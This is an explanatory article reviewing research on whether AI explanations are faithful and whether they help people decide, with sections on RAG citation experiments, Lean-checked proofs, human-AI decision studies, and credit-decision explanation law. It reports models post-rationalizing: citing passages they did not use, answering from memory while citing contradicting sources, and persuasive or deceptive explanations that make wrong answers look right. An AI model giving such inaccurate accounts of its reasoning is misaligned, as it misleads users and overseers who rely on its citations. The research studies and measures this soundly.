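The dataset's answer to the bacon sandwich question is yes, but Chen and colleagues warn that this may not be true of the real Casablanca. An engine's evaluation of a difficult position is also an estimate, but anyone can test it by playing on from that position.

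Testing explanations by prediction is harder when there is no list of possible answers. Suppose a model's explanation of its summaries is that they focus on the people and places named in the document. A reader who believes this could write a summary full of names and still not match the model's, because many summaries would fit the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the reader the model's real summary among fakes that contain few names, and asking which is real. The result would depend on how good the fakes are. Mayne and colleagues still describe free-text answers as an open problem for their method.

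General knowledge questions are also harder to alter. Replacing Casablanca with Rome changes the religion, the language and the cuisine, so a different answer wouldn't show which mattered. Inserting random words changes less but produces questions nobody would ask. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, try to avoid both problems by editing questions in controlled ways, and test the edited questions on human and model predictors.

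### The hummingbird and the dollar bill

Mayne and colleagues use an example from Chen and colleagues to show how missing facts can spoil a test. A model says that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on the other side, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The example was a demonstration in the instructions for a language model that had to write follow-up questions, not an experimental result.

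The model's stated method is to compare weights. A reader who knows that a dollar bill weighs about 1 gram will predict that the model will answer yes. But if the model believes the bill weighs 2 grams, it will answer no, even though it is using the method it described. The test would then count a faithful explanation as a failure. To predict the answer, the reader needs to know the model's beliefs about banknotes as well as its method.

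Chen and colleagues decided that readers should use their own knowledge wherever an explanation leaves a gap, because checking what the model treats as true for every follow-up question would take too long. They accept that this can make a consistent model look inconsistent. For example, if a model's explanation for an answer is that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader will expect it to answer that pigs can too. But a model that doesn't treat pigs as omnivores could answer no without contradicting its explanation.

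Readers may also disagree about what an explanation covers. One model explained its answer about whether a monkey would outlive a human by comparing their average lifespans. Some people thought this explanation helped them predict the model's answer about turtles and sharks, since the same comparison would apply. Others thought it didn't, since it gave no lifespan for either animal. Across the follow-up questions in this dataset, agreement between people was only about 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

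Chess reduces this problem because everyone can see where the pieces stand, but a reader may still need to know how highly the model values a rook compared with two bishops.

A tester could make the dollar-bill question more like chess by including the bill's weight. But a language model may use a fact learned in training instead of the one in its input, which is a serious problem for systems that cite their sources.

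### Citations as explanations

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The software puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt, and the model marks its statements with the numbers of the passages they refer to. Readers take "[1]" to mean that a statement came from passage 1, so a citation is a short explanation.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped to cause the statement. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that says so. It may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a passage that agreed. The reader sees the same text either way. Wallat and colleagues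 call the second case post-rationalization.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses "faithful" differently, calling a citation faithful if the source supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes a 2025 benchmark in which the source supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search. These figures measure correctness, not how often the systems used the pages they cited.

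Someone who only wants to check a fact can use any page that supports it. Faithfulness matters to someone who expects the system to follow its sources. Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers questions about doses and cites the hospital's guide. It might read the doses from the guide, or it might answer from memory and add the citation afterwards, and nobody could tell which from its answers until the hospital revises the guide. After that, a chatbot that reads the guide will give the new dose, but one that answers from memory may go on giving the old one.

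### From 57% to one citation in seven

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. Their experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The experimenters copy a few words that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage.
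3. The model answers the question again.
4. The experimenters check whether it now cites the altered passage for those words.

The researchers added a few words without context to a passage. They counted a citation of that passage as post-rationalization, because the added words gave the model no reason to rely on it. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had originally judged the passage relevant but not cited it, in 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and in 12% when the passage was random.

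*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

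Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, because a model might have cited the altered passage without the extra words. They ran the model on the same passages with the words left out, and calculated

effect of the words = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | words left out)

The importance of the control depends on which passage they altered:

- If the model had seen the passage but not cited it, the control rate is zero. Leaving out the words restores the original prompt, and the model was set to give the same answer to the same prompt every time.
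- If the passage came from a different question, the control rate was 0.2%.
- If the model had already cited the passage for another sentence, and a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100%. With the added words, the model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time. This looks alarming until one notices that it cited them even more often without the words.

For passages the model had seen but not cited, the effect was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one citation in seven. On a fourth set, based on web pages, the effect was only 2.9%.

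These figures are far below 57% partly because the experimenters counted different cases. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the second answer repeated the words in question, which were 63% to 70% of the total, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all cases. Counting all cases would reduce the 57% to between 36% and 40%, which is still much higher than these figures. The control does not explain the difference, since the control rate for this kind of passage is zero.

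The rest may come from the models and their instructions. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original, while Qwen had to choose exactly one passage per sentence. Command R+ also wrote each answer without citations before writing it again with them, which probably encourages post-rationalization. The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they don't show how much each difference matters.

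Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had made by training the same Qwen model to search for information and rewarding it for correct final answers. None of the three cited more faithfully than the original. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the one clear difference was an increase of 3 percentage points in post-rationalization. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because wrong citations did not reduce the reward. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave all the models the same passages instead of letting them search, so the trained models may behave differently in normal use.

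The experiment shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, and it measures how often this happens when someone plants those words. It does not show that one in seven ordinary citations is unfaithful. The model's first citation, to the passage about Ledger, may have been entirely faithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading, that the model was only following its instructions, since the passage it cited did contain the words of its answer.

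### Did the answer come from the page?

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the answer instead of the citation. They replaced a fact, usually a year, with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. A model that answered with the false fact had used the passages, while one that gave the original fact had relied on memory.

For example, the passages were changed to give 1967 as the year Apple released the first iPhone. The model answered "June 29, 1967" and cited two of them. The citations are faithful even though the answer is absurd. In another case, the passages gave 1952 as the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. The model correctly answered 1977 but cited three passages that contradicted this answer.

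Across six models with up to about 15 billion weights, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, probably because larger models remember more. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, so checking for missing citations would catch few of them.

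These rates depend on details of the method. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they corrected this, one model's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate was also higher when the false year was further from the true one, at 4.6% for a gap of two to five years and 16.3% for a gap of 120 to 200 years.

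Small changes to the date are better evidence of whether a model relies on the passage because, as in the Canberra example, a model that rejects an impossible date might have relied on the passage if the date had been right. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false date but added that the source seemed to be wrong, which is more helpful than either following the passage or ignoring it.

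Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory with software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance. They argue that such software must fail because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, since even a perfect checker could not detect post-rationalization when the page and the model's memory agree. But it doesn't explain this result, because the experimenters had removed the true year from every passage. A careful checker would have noticed that the cited passages contradicted the answers, so the experiment shows that these checkers overlook altered dates.

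Looking inside a model could help in those cases. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it for the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on the name "Uganda" appearing in both the document and the question. Its internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the components involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.

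This suggests that the model selects citations through a process partly separate from the one that produces its answer. It isn't proof, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, and they mapped the components in only one model with one document at a time.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics lies between chess and questions about Casablanca. A theorem has an exact statement, and a program can check every step of a proof, but there is no list of possible proofs to choose from. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the standard definition of a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, so whether a sequence is a proof doesn't depend on how anyone found it.

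The best recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof consists of millions of lines in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and that no paper explains it in ordinary language. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation behind Lean confirmed that the proof was correct a day after its release.

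The proof therefore establishes that the hypothesis is true, but it gives mathematicians little idea why. It also doesn't record how Claude found the argument. Claude may have tried a hundred failed approaches, or taken the main idea from a paper in its training data, and the proof would be equally valid. Alpöge has said that he made it long partly as a joke and expects most of its steps to turn out to be unnecessary, though valid.

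Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that a computer check also has a limit, because it applies only to the statement in the code, which a person has to compare with the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If the code also allows zero, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but it would accept a proof of a true statement weaker than the intended one. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code for 290 mathematical results. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

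Some mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that believing them is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly report on mathematics and AI, describes a race to simplify AI proofs. A shorter proof would explain the theorem better, but it would probably be a worse record of how the model found the proof, since people would have removed the detours.

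### What the rules of a game settle

The rules of chess, a complete description of the board and a strong engine are useful for checking whether a comment is true, but much less useful for checking whether it is faithful.

Testing faithfulness requires inputs that can change in one respect at a time and outputs that are easy to compare. Games often provide both, and so do the patient records used by Mayne and colleagues, even though nobody can be sure from such a record whether the patient has heart disease. The Riemann proof, by contrast, is certainly correct, but no obvious small change to the problem would show how Claude solved it.

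A tester doesn't always need to know the correct answer either, since the contradiction between a model's two answers about the river and the salt flat was visible without a map. Open-domain questions even have one advantage over chess, which is that a tester can plant a false fact, such as an iPhone from 1967. If that fact appears in the answer, it almost certainly came from the page. Chess has no equivalent because the position is whatever the tester sets up.

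Testing a model on games doesn't remove the problem of memory. The model may recognise a position from a famous game, play the winning move it remembers and then write a sound analysis of it. That would be post-rationalization too, like answering from memory and then finding a page to cite, and both the move and the analysis would pass a check with an engine.

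## Do explanations help people decide better?

An explanation of a model's diagnosis helps a doctor if it leads to a better decision about the patient than the diagnosis alone would. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people a series of questions with an AI system's advice, adding explanations to some of the questions, and comparing how often people answer correctly with and without them.

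### Following right advice and recovering from wrong advice

Two rates determine how well people do with advice. The following rate is how often they accept the advice when it is right. The recovery rate is how often they reject the advice and find the right answer when it is wrong. If p is the share of advice that is right, then

accuracy = p × following rate + (1 − p) × recovery rate

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. People who follow 95% of its right advice and correct 10% of its wrong advice will be right in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78% of cases, so they would do better to accept all its advice. If they follow 90% of the right advice and correct 50% of the wrong advice, they will be right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of cases, which is better than the system alone.

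Right advice is four times as common as wrong advice in this example. If people follow right advice one percentage point less often, they therefore have to correct wrong advice four points more often to keep the same overall accuracy. With a system that is right 95% of the time, they would have to correct it 19 points more often, so the better the system, the harder it is for a person to improve on it by being sceptical.

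On a yes-or-no question, rejecting wrong advice leaves only the right answer. With more options, a person who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is wrong, and they then answer on their own, which Avery does correctly 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery is therefore right 82% of the time and Blake 55%.

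A person can have a low recovery rate without being careless. Fok and Weld point out that someone who is right 60% of the time should follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even though this will occasionally lead to a mistake.

### Early experiments and the case for verification

Fok and Weld describe an influential experiment by Bansal and others (2021) in which people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered logic questions with an AI's help. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone when they saw explanations for its answers. But they also did so when they saw only its answer and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

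Reviews of many experiments have found similar results. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled results from nine articles and found that people did better with explained AI advice than without help, but no better than with the advice alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covered 27 articles and also found that people did better with explained advice than without help (4,589 participants), but that explanations added only a little to the advice itself (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the small benefit may be an overestimate.

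Some experiments did find a clear benefit. To explain why, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In their main example, the AI's answer is that a maze has a way from the entrance to the exit, and its explanation is a drawing of the path. A person who would otherwise have to trust the AI or solve the maze can instead follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Even an AI that made many mistakes could be helpful, because the person would only have to solve the mazes where the drawn path failed.

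Vasconcelos and others (2023) ran a maze experiment of this kind. Fok and Weld draw on it to argue that an explanation only has to make checking easy enough to be worth the effort. Drawing 90% of the path might be enough. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that showing the path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the reader would still have to measure the paths to the other two.

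Highlighting part of a text can let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. But if the system calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still has to check the rest of the review, which in Fok and Weld's example ends by calling the film terrible.

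Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in five tasks let people check the AI's advice, and in all five, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, advice with a confidence score was enough. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld both proposed the theory and decided which explanations allowed checking, and it is easier to see an explanation as checkable after learning that it worked.

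### Questions that readers cannot easily check

Later experiments tested explanations written by language models. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta gave the right answer half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

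The last two columns of the table show the accuracy calculated from the two rates using the formula. The final column is valid only if people would behave the same way with a better system, which they might not.

| What came with the answer | Following rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy, system right 50% | Accuracy, system right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
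| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Showing sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Recovery was low throughout because the experimenters had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

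Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. This suggests that readers catch some mistakes that are visible on the page. However, the contradictions occurred by chance, and the three questions they appeared in may have been easier for other reasons.

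The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's links.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasively the explanations were worded. They had 320 people predict, from short descriptions, either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. GPT-4o's predictions came alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

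Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase with persuasive explanations fell just short of significance. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because readers found them overdone, and they also slowed people down. Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy did not rise.

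### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations had no benefit in one task and a large benefit in another. In the first experiment, 27 students worked on visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their own answer each time. The explanations made the students more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

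The second experiment divided 100 people into five groups and used puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People working alone solved 24.6%. The four groups with AI advice solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a map of the important image regions or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference. Recovery was lowest with written explanations, at 16.2%, and highest with probabilities, at 37.5%, but this difference could be due to chance.

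The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Eighty people in four groups answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on 60% of them.

| What people saw | Following rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
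| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group with the language model's explanations did better than the AI. Those explanations raised both rates, whereas Theta's had raised one and lowered the other. Even so, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

The gain of 24 percentage points is very large for this field, but it comes from groups of 20 students answering ten selected questions. Nobody answered the questions without AI, so the experiment can't show whether people did better with AI than they would have alone.

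### Fact-checking with the evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen as the advice. The study is also a chapter of Sun's thesis on explanations. The 208 participants saw eight claims, including one that a windmill could "spin until it falls apart" without producing as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Participants could open the two documents the AI had used, and then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

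One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. For the windmill, the explanation was that the claim misrepresented a quotation. The quotation's author had written that a turbine on a good site could generate the energy used to build it within three years. A second group saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw no real explanation.

People used right verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7%. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to either rate. With an explanation of the verdict, for example, people used 76.1% of the right verdicts and 39.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 72.8% and 35.5% without any explanation. The rate for wrong verdicts is not directly comparable with those in the other experiments, because people who rejected a verdict did not have to give their own answer.

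Explanations did change how people worked. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, and those who trusted it less on the documents. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people judge the AI's verdicts successfully with or without an explanation. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without it. Easy access to evidence also has risks. The experimenters had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics.

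### Why the results differ

The verification thesis accounts for much of the pattern. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. A description of a student doesn't settle whether the student will pass, even with an explanation. Someone who doesn't know Brazil's population can't check a figure for it without looking it up, but they can notice when two figures don't support the conclusion.

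But the thesis doesn't predict every result. Fok and Weld listed the explanations of logic questions in Bansal's experiment among those that do not allow checking. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that experiment, and people did much worse with them than with the language model's. So the way an explanation is written can matter as much as the kind of question. People could also, in principle, check the visual puzzles, since all the shapes are on the screen. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers found it hard to translate words into shapes, but the AI system that explained the puzzles was also weaker than the one used for the other task.

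How much an explanation helps also depends on what other information people have. In the LSAT experiment, the probabilities were nearly useless because the model was often very confident in its wrong answers, so an explanation could add a lot. In the fact-checking experiment, everyone could already read the evidence, so an explanation could add less.

The same behaviour can also lead to better or worse decisions depending on how accurate the system is. When Theta was right half the time, people with sources alone did best. If it were right 80% of the time and people behaved the same way, those with both sources and explanations would do best, because following right answers would count for more. Explanations that only made people more likely to agree with the system would then seem to improve their decisions. Yet every group in the table would still do worse than the system, so people would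 do better by copying its answers.

Another possible reason is that most experiments give people no chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies from a review by Vaccaro and others, which had found that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the studies included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people got explanations but no such feedback, the pair did clearly worse than its better member, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, the pair did 0.3 standard deviations better, but the range of plausible values, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

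Feedback could plausibly help, since a doctor who learns how each case turned out can see which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. However, none of the 74 studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies might account for any apparent benefit. Marusich and colleagues told people after every answer whether they had been right, but explanations still did not improve accuracy. People may need more than 20 answers to learn when to distrust an explanation, or those explanations may have contained nothing to learn from.

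### Does a useful explanation have to be faithful?

None of these experiments measured whether the explanations were faithful, and some could not have been faithful. Kim and colleagues generated Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Theta had done no reasoning, so there was no process for the explanations to describe.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful. If an AI draws a path that leads through a maze, the maze has a way out, even if the AI guessed the answer and drew the path afterwards. Similarly, a sound argument for an LSAT answer shows that the answer is right, no matter who thought of the argument or when. But a faithful explanation may be no more help in checking an answer than a printout of the model's weights.

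An explanation can improve decisions even if it neither describes the model nor proves its answer. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used simple models to predict people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. For each prediction, GPT-4 wrote a reason based on each feature, such as a person's education, without access to the models' workings. But showing people these reasons, either one at a time or all at once, did not significantly change accuracy or reliance among the 134 participants in the income task or the 150 in the reoffending task.

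Li and colleagues then built a program to choose which reasons to show. It estimated the best answer by combining the model's prediction with what the person would probably have decided alone, and showed the reasons it estimated were most likely to lead the person to that answer. People became more accurate and accepted fewer wrong predictions. Much as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong, the benefit came from choosing what to show based on whether the model's prediction should be trusted in that case. However, the program was steering people, and anyone who believed they were reading the model's real reasons would have been mistaken.

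Faithfulness matters when people can't check an AI's answer directly and judge its method instead, which is the usual situation when a model predicts illness, debt or crime. Fok and Weld therefore go too far when they call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decisions. They mention a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. This gives a doctor good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but only if the system really used that mark. If it didn't, the doctor may reject a sound diagnosis.

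Faithfulness matters even more to someone who wants to predict or repair a system. If the maze program fails on large mazes, a developer needs to know how it really searches. A developer who relied on a path the program drew after guessing would look for the fault in the wrong part of the program. A model's stated reasons can similarly mislead other language models that try to predict its answers.

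Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging language models' explanations by whether they help people make good decisions and act effectively. They would treat an explanation as an argument for a person to assess. For example, they suggest that a medical system could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. They recommend testing such a system with experiments that compare accuracy, time, workload and harmful mistakes with and without the explanations.

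A doctor who can confirm each piece of evidence in the patient's records can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, because the evidence is just as good whether or not the model used it. The view that nobody can safely act on such an explanation is therefore too strict.

Treating explanations as arguments is risky if people can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Herrewijnen et al. cite work by Palta et al. and Fan et al. in which people often found a model's reasons persuasive when its answer was wrong. Ajwani et al. call this "adversarial helpfulness", because a model that justifies whatever answer it is given will make a wrong one look right. Marusich et al. cite an experiment by Danry et al. in which deliberately deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

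Many readers also assume that a model's argument for an answer describes how the model found it. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Nine thought its responses showed, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because it cited sources, and others because it worked through a maths problem step by step. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. The misunderstanding may not harm someone who then checks the law, but it could mislead someone who uses the explanation to decide which other legal questions to trust ChatGPT with.

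## What does someone challenging a decision need from an explanation?

A doctor can reject an AI system's advice, but someone whose bank has refused them a loan can only challenge the decision or apply again. They may want to correct an error in their records, find out what to change before reapplying, or show that the bank discriminated against them. American and European law give them different rights to an explanation.

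### The reasons an American lender has to give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant its "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues examine how this duty applies to lenders that use complex models. According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

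The rule therefore requires the lender to disclose the actual basis of the decision, but not to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender could give "length of credit history" as a reason without saying how long a history would have been enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, stated in 2022 that this duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with much of its other guidance, but the Act and the official interpretation remain in effect. A 2026 rule that changed other parts of Regulation B kept the notice requirement.

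The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve or correct errors. A false reason defeats the first purpose because a lender could hide discrimination behind it. Even a true reason can fail to help applicants improve or correct errors.

### Choosing the reasons from attribution scores

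The law doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues study one that Nair and others at the bank Wells Fargo proposed, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It works like this:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value, as in SHAP, with the reference as the baseline. The output is the log-odds of default, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability of default.
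4. Name the factors with the largest values as the principal reasons.

The scores therefore depend on which reference the bank chooses.

Suppose each missing year of credit history adds 0.1 to the log-odds, and each percentage point of the credit limit in use adds 0.03. An applicant has two years of history and uses 60% of the limit. If we compare the applicant with someone who barely qualified, with three years and 30%, history contributes 0.1 and credit use 0.9. If we compare the applicant with a very strong one, with 20 years and 20%, history contributes 1.8 and credit use 1.2. A notice with room for one reason would list credit use under the first comparison and history under the second.

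Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law supports comparing the applicant with a reference close to the standard for approval. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, and applicants need to know where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. The law does not clearly rule out the stronger profile, since the other official example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants.

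The law gives less guidance on factors that work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Score under the bank's procedure | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
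| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. But if the applicant was 3.5 above the cut-off, correcting either of these alone would not have reversed the refusal, while correcting either of the other two factors alone would have. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

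Ranking factors by the last column does not always work, because it would attribute a penalty to neither of two bad factors if either alone were enough to cause it, as with the guarantor and the collateral. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A lender can defend the procedure's scores as a fair division of responsibility, but it would still have to show why that division should decide which factors it tells the applicant about.

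### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

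The Court ruled that European law entitled her to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is intelligible enough, and it can't use the system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. If the company's stated method and its real one gave different results, it has to explain the difference.

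Checking that the explanation is true is harder for the person. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving CK the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not require this list. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court may therefore be able to check an explanation when the person cannot.

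The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This wording emphasises understanding and doesn't expressly require an account of how the model reached its output, although a false account of the decision's main elements could hardly count as meaningful. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

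Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It will therefore probably be used mainly when an employee makes the decision after seeing a model's output. Even some of these decisions may fall under the GDPR, because the Court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect for reasons like these.

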